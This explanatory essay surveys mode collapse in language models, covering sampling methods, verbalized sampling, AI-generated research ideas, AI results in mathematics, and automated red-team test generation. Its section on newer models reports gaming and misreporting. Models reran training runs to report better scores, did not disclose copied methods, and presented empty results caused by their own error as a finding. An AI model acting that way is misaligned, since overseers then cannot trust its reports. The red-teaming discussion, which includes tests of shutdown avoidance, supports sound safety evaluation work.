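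*Turning Up the Heat* by Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p and claimed that it produces better and more varied text than other samplers. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed its data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to rate text from three samplers, but left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Their claim that min-p "consistently" beat top-p rested on a single test that pooled all the settings, including one with a badly chosen top-p value of 0.1.

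Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for 12 comparisons in total. Min-p had a statistically significant lead in five of them, but after a correction for the number of tests, only one lead, in quality, remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, in which min-p led only at settings where its own quality and diversity ratings were lower than at other settings. A user free to choose the settings would therefore gain nothing from min-p.

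Min-p may still have a small benefit, since all 12 differences in the first study favored it and the correction was strict. But the data don't support the claim that the benefit is consistent.

The dispute matters because min-p was the only sampling remedy Jiang and colleagues tried in the Artificial Hivemind study. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. In their later critique of that study, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that there was little reason to expect a sampler with no demonstrated effect on diversity to help. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about methods that work differently, such as changing the prompt.

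### Choosing a varied subset

Temperature, top-p and min-p sampling all draw each answer independently. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes that ten independent answers often cluster around one idea because nothing discourages similarity. It proposes generating a larger pool and choosing a varied subset with a determinantal point process, which gives each subset a probability proportional to the determinant of its matrix of pairwise similarities. For two answers with a similarity of s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while a near-duplicate pair at 0.96 gets 0.08.

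Selecting answers from a pool works with any model, but it can't add ideas that aren't in the pool, and the results depend on the similarity measure. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ways to make each answer depend on the others during generation, such as sampling without replacement or penalizing tokens that other answers already use. These methods require control over the decoding software.

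### Asking again, in four ways

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting eight answers to each of NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The four methods were repeating the prompt in fresh conversations, paraphrasing it each time, adding a system prompt that began "You are a producer of unique answers", and keeping the earlier answers in the conversation while asking for a different one.

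Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer in the same conversation brought all three models roughly level with the eight researchers who answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro exceeded the researchers' utility score. But eight colleagues are an easy comparison, and they answered separately, whereas each model could see all its earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

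Paraphrasing helped DeepSeek-R1 more in Misaki and Akiba's test, adding about as many distinct answers as raising the temperature to 1.0. It also works across separate conversations, whereas asking for another answer leaves the first answer of each conversation unchanged and makes the model process a longer text each time.

### Asking for a list

When a model lists its answers in one reply, each answer can depend on the ones before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models. Their prompts asked for one answer, two different answers, or as many as possible. The table shows the results for a randomly chosen model on real users' questions. Coverage is the total quality of the distinct answers, as a share of the highest total 50 answers could reach.

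| Answers requested at a time | Distinct answers in 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| As many as possible | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for a list doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality, and later items were worse than earlier ones. On the handwritten NoveltyBench prompts, answers in lists were about two thirds shorter than single answers. A list is therefore better suited to names or premises than to finished stories.

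### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling asks the model to list several responses and give a probability for each. The basic prompt is "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee." The rationale is that a model's most likely reply depends on what the prompt asks for. A model that always gives its most likely reply will return the same joke whenever it is asked for one, but if asked for five jokes with probabilities, it will return the most likely set, which may resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining text.

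*Verbalized Sampling* tests three variants. VS-Standard uses the basic prompt, VS-CoT tells the model to think step by step first, and VS-Multi asks for five more answers with probabilities on each later turn of the conversation. The researchers compared these with other prompts, collecting 30 answers per topic with each method. Direct prompting took 30 calls, while the list methods took six calls of five answers each. The scores are average embedding distances across models, multiplied by 100.

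| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another" on each turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| VS-Standard | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| VS-CoT | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| VS-Multi | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

VS-Standard's headline gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times is relative to asking for one answer per call. Its gain over asking for a plain list of answers was 20% for poems, 17% for stories and 6% for jokes, so most of the benefit came from asking for several answers at once. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) ranked the three methods in the same order. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with VS-Standard. The gap between the last two methods was larger for poems, which scored 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with VS-Standard.

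Average distance can stay high in this comparison even when a model repeats itself across calls. If a model returned the same five jokes in all six calls, only 75 of the 435 pairs would be identical, so the score would still be 83% of the average distance between different jokes. With a list method, it therefore helps to count the distinct ideas across calls as well.

The prompt can also ask only for answers below a set probability, such as 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowering this limit made poems, stories and jokes more varied. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones. VS-Standard reduced quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models, while VS-CoT and VS-Multi improved it in the larger ones. The researchers kept the lists short because quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

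The paper also reports that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, which means it reaches 66.8% of the base model's score, not that it reverses 66.8% of the loss from post-training. If a base model scored 30 and its post-trained version 15, raising the score to 20 would reach two thirds of the base level but reverse only a third of the loss. Full recovery isn't necessarily the goal, since some of a base model's variety comes from bad answers.

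### What the stated probabilities mean

The model writes the probabilities in a verbalized list as text. They are not read from its token probabilities and may not match how often it gives each answer. In the paper's example, five direct requests for a coffee joke all return the one about the coffee that got mugged, but the verbalized list omits that joke and gives five others probabilities of 0.07 to 0.18.

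Models also fail to follow probabilities they are given. Misaki and Akiba told GPT-4o to answer "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70% of the time. The error they report equals the error from answering "tails" in all 1,000 trials. A user who needs answers in fixed proportions is better off having a program draw them with a random number generator.

The exact probabilities a model states may not matter much for diversity. In the verbalized sampling paper's simulations of conversations about donating to charity, one of the two best versions picked a candidate at random instead of using the stated probabilities.

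### Independent tests in 2026

Liu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, their plain list prompt. With 50 answers per question on the handwritten NoveltyBench prompts, GPT-4o's coverage was 11.0% with the plain list and 8.7% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, coverage was 10.0% and 9.2%. With the original verbalized-sampling prompt, GPT-4o reached 7.3%, the same as with a matching prompt that didn't mention probabilities. Both models date from 2024, so we can't tell from this test whether stronger models benefit more.

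Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on writing mathematics problems and comments on student essays. In their prompt, they asked for 20 responses, each with an estimated probability, and told the model to "Randomly sample the responses from the full distribution." This lowered the average embedding similarity of GPT-5.2's mathematics problems from 0.65 to 0.39 and of Gemini's from 0.54 to 0.34. Human-written problems from a published curriculum scored 0.35, so by this measure Gemini's were about as varied.

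The kinds of problem changed much less. Plain computation made up 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models' problems under direct prompting. The two diversity prompts lowered that share to 64%, but problems that ask students to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed rare. Part of the apparent gain came from new numbers and names, since masking them removed between a quarter and a half of the frontier models' reduction in word overlap.

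The second diversity prompt asked for 20 responses representing "diverse instructional values", without probabilities. It did about as well on mathematics, with similarities of 0.40 for GPT-5.2 and 0.34 for Gemini. Some small models became more repetitive with verbalized sampling. For example, word overlap in Qwen 2.5 7B's essay comments rose from 0.50 to 0.77.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Multi-turn verbalized sampling produced more varied test scenarios than single-shot generation, especially with stronger models. But the two methods differ in the number of turns as well as in whether the model is asked for probabilities. Together, these tests support asking for several answers at once, but it is uncertain whether also asking for probabilities helps.

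### Random strings as seeds

A random seed can vary the answer even when every user starts a new conversation. In Smith's experiment with names, adding random text to the prompt more than doubled the number of different names. Misaki and Akiba's prompt tells the model to generate a random string itself and then "manipulate it to generate one diverse response."

DeepSeek-R1 usually did this by listing options and using the string to choose one. With fixed options, a common method was to add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With five options numbered 0 to 4, the remainder is 3, so the model picks option 3. For creative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 more often made a template and used parts of the string to fill in different elements.

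The characters needn't be perfectly random. Misaki and Akiba prove that if they are independent, the bias in the final choice is at most

½ × √(M − 1) × Π 2dᵢ

where M is the number of options (a prime number in the simplest version) and dᵢ measures how far character i is from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five options and dᵢ = 0.25, each character halves the limit, and ten characters bring it below 0.001.

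The result depends on the options the model lists, because a fair draw from five stock ideas still gives a stock idea. The method can also fail if the model uses only the first character of the string, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do the arithmetic. In the NoveltyBench comparison, the seed prompt gave the most distinct answers but had slightly lower utility than raising the temperature to 1.0. The seed prompt ran at a temperature of 0.6, and combining it with the higher temperature might work better.

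Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) added seeds during training by attaching a meaningless random prefix to each example. They then gave the model a new prefix for each answer. On small artificial tasks, this produced varied answers even with greedy decoding, and worked about as well as raising the temperature. The method requires training, so users of a finished model can't apply it.

### Several models, or a base model

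Using several models helps only if their most common answers differ, and models from different developers often give the same ones. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, splitting 50 answers between the two best models raised coverage from 23.8% to 25.6% on real users' questions but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on handwritten questions. Choosing the best model for each question would have given 33.0% and 59.6%, but that requires knowing the results in advance. A router, a small program trained to predict the best model, reached 26.3% on real users' questions, compared with 23.8% for the best single model. Using more than two models did not help further.

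A base model gives more varied answers but takes more work, because the prompt has to look like the start of a text, such as a numbered list of jokes with the first few filled in. Many of its answers will be unusable. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge model preferred the base model's news summaries to the reference summaries 26% to 48% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% for the final post-trained models. If one answer in four is usable, getting 20 good answers takes about 80 samples and a way to filter them.

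*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) proposes a compromise in which some of the base model's layers are put back into the post-trained model. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety while keeping precision high, and it still helped when combined with verbalized sampling. The method requires access to the weights of both versions.

Another 2026 method changes the model's internal representations while it writes. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* uses "mode collapse" to mean text that starts to loop or narrow as it gets longer. The method weakens self-reinforcing directions in the value cache, where the model stores information about earlier tokens. Ordinary decoding typically collapsed when entropy fell to about 2.0 nats per token, equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. With the method, text remained stable down to 0.8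 nats, or 2.2 tokens. The method is useful for long, focused texts, but these results don't show that it would make separate answers to one prompt differ more.

### Can prompting and sampling be enough?

Karouzos and colleagues say that changes at inference time, when the model is already in use, can't solve diversity collapse on their own. But the only such change they tested was removing the model's written reasoning, at a temperature of 0.6. *Verbalized Sampling* did test prompts on models from successive stages of post-training and found gains at every stage.

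Zhang and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that prompts can bring out varied answers, but call these workarounds cumbersome and want models that vary by default. Software can hide much of the inconvenience. For example, a chatbot could request five answers in the background and show each user one at random. This takes more computation, and all five answers must be good enough to show.

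Tan and colleagues' results are better evidence for the limits of prompting, since their prompts hardly added the rarer kinds of mathematics problem. Ordinary training with SFT or DPO on human-written problems didn't fix this either, and the two most common kinds still made up 96% of the output from two small models. Training that directly rewards diversity, such as DARLING, can make a model's default answers more varied, but nobody has compared it with the best prompts on these tasks.

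Prompting is enough for many tasks in which one person needs varied ideas. It is less reliable when the answers must include kinds of ideas that the model rarely produces.

### Choosing a method

1. Collect at least 20 answers to the plain prompt at temperature 1, if the service allows it, and count the distinct ideas. If there are enough, stop.
2. Choose a method from the table according to the task and the access available.
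3. Compare it with the plain prompt at the same total number of answers. Count distinct ideas across separate calls, and have someone judge the quality without knowing which method produced each answer.
4. Add probabilities, a seed or a second model one at a time, and keep each only if it improves the result.

| Task | With a chat window or API | With the weights as well |
|---|---|---|
| Many short ideas for one person | Request lists of about five, then ask for different ones in the same conversation | Add ideas from a base model and filter them |
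| Several long texts | Request a list of premises, then write each text in a new conversation | Try restoring some base-model layers |
| One answer for each of many users | Request a list and have a program pick at random, or use a string seed with a strong reasoning model | Train with a diversity reward |
| Choices in fixed proportions | Use a random number generator outside the model | The same |
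| Coverage of known categories | Name each category and request answers for it separately | Fine-tune on examples from every category, then check that the rare ones appear |
| One correct answer | Don't ask for diversity; take several attempts only if there is a way to check them or vote | The same |

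## Using models to generate research ideas

A research group that wants ideas from a language model usually has it generate many candidates, removes the duplicates, checks the rest against published work, ranks what is left and carries out the best. A lack of variety causes problems at every step. The model soon produces mostly repeats, so the group pays for thousands of ideas and keeps a few hundred. Ideas that cluster around familiar methods are more likely to have been published already. Ranking can only select from the ideas the model produced. If the group carries out two versions of the same idea, it spends months on duplicate work.

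Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) describe the best-documented run of this pipeline in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They built an idea generator on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had experts compare its proposals with those of human researchers. That model is long out of date, so its scores don't reflect what current models can do, but the study shows where such a pipeline loses variety.

### From 4,000 ideas to 200

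Si and colleagues restricted the ideas to new ways of prompting models, a subject within natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The seven topics included reducing bias and improving factual accuracy. For each topic, the model searched a database for up to 120 related papers and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short seed ideas. Each prompt contained six worked examples, the abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the top-scoring ones, and the titles of all earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them.

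The model still repeated earlier ideas. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by inspecting pairs. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off, so a longer run would have added very few.

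The figure of 200 is rough, partly because each new idea has to differ from *all* earlier ones, so false matches become more likely as the list grows. If the embedding wrongly matched one in a thousand pairs of different ideas, and these errors were independent, an original idea arriving after 1,000 others would have a 63% chance of being discarded. The real effect is smaller because most of the earlier ideas resemble one another, so the errors aren't independent, but the rule could still cause some of the leveling-off. The rule can also overcount, because two descriptions of one idea can easily score below 0.8 and count as different.

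A count of distinct ideas doesn't show which kinds of research are missing. A model could produce 200 different prompting tricks and never propose a new dataset or a negative result. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the overall distribution of model ideas with the distribution of ideas in papers by people.

### Checking against the literature

Ideas that differ from one another may still not be new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by models and asked them to look for similar existing work rather than rate how novel the documents seemed. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents didn't credit their sources, and built-in plagiarism detectors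 didn't catch them.

The 24% rate comes from only 50 documents, so the true rate could be between about 14% and 37%. Experts who look for overlap will also find some in people's proposals, so not all of the 24% is specific to models. In the 2024 comparison, where reviewers only had to score novelty, 80 of 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a method wasn't new, and those reviews covered both human and model ideas.

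Gupta and Pruthi's instruction to the experts to look for earlier papers matters more than the exact percentage, because a reviewer asked only to score novelty may not think to look for them. Automatic checks can't replace such experts yet. In controlled experiments, Gupta and Pruthi found plagiarism detectors inadequate even at catching ideas a model had deliberately copied.

### Ranking, and the blind comparison

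Si and colleagues ranked the surviving ideas by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the better of two, over five rounds, pairing ideas with similar scores. On real conference submissions, the model told an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time. But when they used the experts' ratings to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the research ideas, the model's ranking matched the experts' only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

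A judge this weak is nearly useless for finding rare good ideas. Suppose 10 of 200 ideas are excellent, and the judge classifies both excellent and ordinary ideas correctly 53.3% of the time. It will pass about 5 of the excellent ideas and 89 of the others, which raises the share of excellent ideas from 5% to 5.7%.

Experts also struggled to judge research ideas, which are harder to assess than results. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on the top and bottom ideas 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviews of finished conference papers.

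For the main comparison, 49 researchers each wrote one proposal, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The generator produced proposals on the same topics. For a third set, one of the people running the study chose from the model's ideas by hand. Only 17 of those 49 choices matched the model's own. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing the source. The table shows the average scores.

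| Score, 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas | Model's ideas, model's choice | Model's ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty held up whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance.

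This result is easy to overinterpret. The model's entries were the top few of about 200 distinct ideas per topic, although the ranking was weak. Each expert submitted only one idea. Of the 49 experts, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model's proposals were also about 30% longer, and added detail alone can make an idea seem more original to a judge. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) but barely with their feasibility scores (0.10), so an exciting idea lost little for being impractical.

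Reviewers also scored proposals one at a time, so they could rate the model's ideas as more novel than people's even though 95% of its raw ideas were repeats.

### Carrying the ideas out

A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings predicted the quality of the finished research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study, without saying whether it came from the model (24 ideas) or an expert (19 ideas). Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

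| Score, 1 to 10 | Experts' ideas, before | after | Model's ideas, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the experts', and these differences are statistically significant. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores than the experts', but that difference isn't significant when each project counts once. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes it significant on every score except novelty, but this overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

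Chance probably accounts for some of the fall in the scores of the model's ideas. Among the ideas that researchers carried out, the model's had initially scored 1.17 points higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness. In the full 2024 study, the lead was 0.4 to 0.5. If the extra 0.7 or so came from chance in the ratings, it would have disappeared on a second rating whatever the experiments showed. That would explain roughly 40% of the difference between the drops in effectiveness for model and human ideas, leaving a large part unexplained.

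Novelty scores may have dropped because reviewers of a finished paper can see exactly what the method does. Si and colleagues also found that these reviewers considered more factors than the reviewers of the proposals had. Scores before and after execution correlated only weakly, and excitement scores for the model's ideas correlated negatively. Excitement scores may therefore be a poor guide to which model-generated ideas a group should carry out first.

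### What newer models do with a whole project

Both studies used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they can't show how much a 2026 model's ideas would lose. In newer tests, the model does the whole project, so they measure something different.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of the system's papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. This shows that the system can complete the process, but it is weak evidence of the quality of its ideas because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

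In a harder test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and excluded gains from reruns. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying existing methods.

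Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' final reports described the new mechanisms at length but barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. It didn't disclose this, and it still didn't match the original. These results come from one task built around one paper.

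Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

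Within a single project, mode collapse would appear as a model relying on its first attempts. A model's first idea is likely to be its most common one, so if it builds on that idea without trying others, the result will resemble what it would produce for other users. The model's preference for its own work also makes it a bad choice for ranking ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics seems to contradict all this. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime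 numbers, working with internal Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A higher share might be expected from AI, since one counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture and a program can test millions of candidates. The share was similar in the October release, where *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others are general proofs.

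These results don't show that the models have a wide range of ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Another result in the release was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major advance at the time. Its paper presents a new sieve and describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

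Some of the year's most impressive mathematics also reuses known ideas, a practice Epoch AI counted as a weakness. Reuse is a problem when nobody can tell whether the old idea works in its new setting, but a valid proof shows that it does.

People also supplied much of the variety. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 different problems and published results on 372 of them (9%). The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems posed, and proved special cases of another 27%. Asking the same model 4,000 times for "an interesting theorem" would probably produce far less variety.

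Success rates like these are easy to overlook. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the October results, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that computing cost $100 to $1,000 each. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per published result was nearer $1,000 to $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem.

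### What a reliable checker changes

A checker is a procedure that distinguishes success from failure without relying on taste. In mathematics it can be Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. With a checker, the average quality of the ideas no longer matters, because a group can generate thousands of mostly bad ideas and keep the one that works without reading the rest.

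*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called FunSearch. A person writes a program with one function missing, together with a scoring routine. The system gives the language model a couple of the better versions of the function so far, and the model writes a new one. The system runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. This cycle repeats up to millions of times.

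One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs (3%) found it, and without a scoring routine those successes could have been missed.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) applies the same approach to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

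Variety still matters when a checker can test the ideas. Suppose each distinct idea has a 1% chance of working, and repeating an idea adds nothing. If 4,000 attempts contain 200 distinct ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If the same number of attempts contains only 40, it is 33%. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success can't take over the whole search. At intervals, it clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

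### Where no checker exists

Most research questions have no such test. No program can determine whether a question is worth asking or whether a historical explanation is convincing. Even in mathematics, where Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, people still have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result matters.

Researchers in experimental fields can test ideas by running experiments, but these are slow and their results are noisy. Testing one idea in the 2025 follow-up took a researcher about 100 hours. Noisy scores can also be misleading, as the reruns in Epoch's test show. If a useless method's score varies randomly around its true average, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. A search that keeps the highest scores will therefore select lucky runs, and a longer search will select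 luckier ones. Using fresh data and a fixed number of runs reduces this problem, but with drawbacks.

Some automated pipelines use another language model as the checker, which brings back the weaknesses of the ranking step. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier work in which model-written reviews concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts did. A search guided by such a reviewer would favor sound but familiar ideas, which a collapsed model already produces.

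### When everyone asks the same model

A model can improve each user's work while making users' work less varied overall. Doshi and Hauser showed this for fiction in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could request one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than stories by people working alone. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were more similar to one another than those written alone.

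Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using the model but the public gets a narrower range of stories. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel also found this pattern when they pooled 28 studies in *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025). People working with a model scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative tasks than people without one, but the diversity of their ideas was 0.86 standard deviations lower. Most of this evidence comes from short tasks and older models, and a researcher who spends a year on an idea has far more time to move away from the starting point than someone writing eight sentences.

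Research groups that get ideas from the same model risk pursuing the same few directions. If 50 groups each draw one idea at random from 200 equally likely ones, they will end up with about 44 different projects. If the model concentrates its answers so heavily that the effective choice is among 20, that number falls to about 18. Some duplication is useful as replication, but here nobody planned it, and the groups may not know about one another. An approach that the model never suggests may also go untested everywhere. No single group can see these problems in its own results, because its project may be perfectly good.

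### A protocol for a research group

1. Have every member write down ideas alone before anyone consults a model. This protects the group's own variety and provides human ideas for the blind rating later.
2. Divide the topic into narrower questions, and give the model a different question and a different set of papers each time. Include material from neighboring fields. Use fresh conversations and short lists, and try models from at least two developers.
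3. Reduce each idea to one sentence stating the question and the method. Remove duplicates on the basis of these sentences, and have a person check a sample of the matches, especially pairs near the threshold.
4. Assign someone to find and record the closest existing paper for every idea that survives a first reading. An idea with no recorded match is unchecked, however new it sounds.
5. If a cheap, reliable test exists, run it on every idea and skip the ranking. Otherwise have at least three people rate the model's ideas and the members' own blind. Score feasibility separately so that excitement can't hide it.
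6. Choose ideas from different clusters instead of simply taking the top of the list. When reviewers barely agree, the difference between third place and thirtieth means little.
7. Run small pilots of several ideas before committing months to one. Fix the measure of success and the number of runs in advance, and have a person read the logs as well as the model's summary.
8. Keep a record of the failures, and compare the original ratings with the outcomes after a year. This is the only way to learn whether the group's ranking works.

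The group must also decide when to stop generating. It can sample in batches of 100 and count the new ideas in each. Suppose a batch costs $70 to generate and sort, and one new idea in 20 is good enough for a pilot. On average, a batch with 40 new ideas then yields two candidates at $35 each, while a batch with three yields 0.15 candidates, or about $470 per candidate. The group should stop using that prompt when the cost per candidate exceeds what it would pay for one. Single batches are noisy (three new ideas in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%), so it is better to wait for two poor batches in a row before stopping.

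A low yield means that this prompt and model will produce few new ideas, though the topic may not be exhausted. The group should then change the source of ideas, for example by using another subquestion, another set of papers or another developer's model, and compare the new batch with everything collected so far. If two such changes in a row produce almost nothing new, the group should stop sampling and spend the remaining money on pilots.

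## Using models to look for unanticipated failures

When a team tests an AI system before release, any failure it misses will reach users. These teams increasingly have a language model write the tests. The model invents a situation, such as a customer asking for a refund on a gift from a relative who has since died, and the tested system responds. A person or another model then judges the response. The team can write tests by hand for failures it already expects. Finding failures that nobody on the team thought of is harder, and depends on how many different situations the model writes.

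### What collapse costs

Suppose the system fails in one situation, and the model writes a test of that situation once in every 1,000 tests on average. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 tests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If mode collapse cuts that rate to one in 100,000, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests falls to 1%, and the team would need 100,000 tests to get back to 63%.

The odds are worse if the system fails only some of the time. If it fails in one out of ten runs in that situation, 1,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of catching the problem before the collapse and a 0.1% chance after it. The missing situation made up only a thousandth of the tests, so the average failure rate barely changes, and a team that watches only the average won't notice the loss.

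### Rewards for unlike tests

Perez and colleagues had language models write evaluations in 2022, and the method scales easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that make a model act as, say, a sales or medical assistant. Claude also wrote multiple-choice questions to test whether these assistants would, for example, avoid being shut down. But the prompts may cover far fewer than 100,000 different situations.

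Training a model to write tests that cause failures can make the repetition worse. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model only for causing failures, so it keeps repeating the first few tests that work. A stronger KL penalty made the tests more varied but much less effective.

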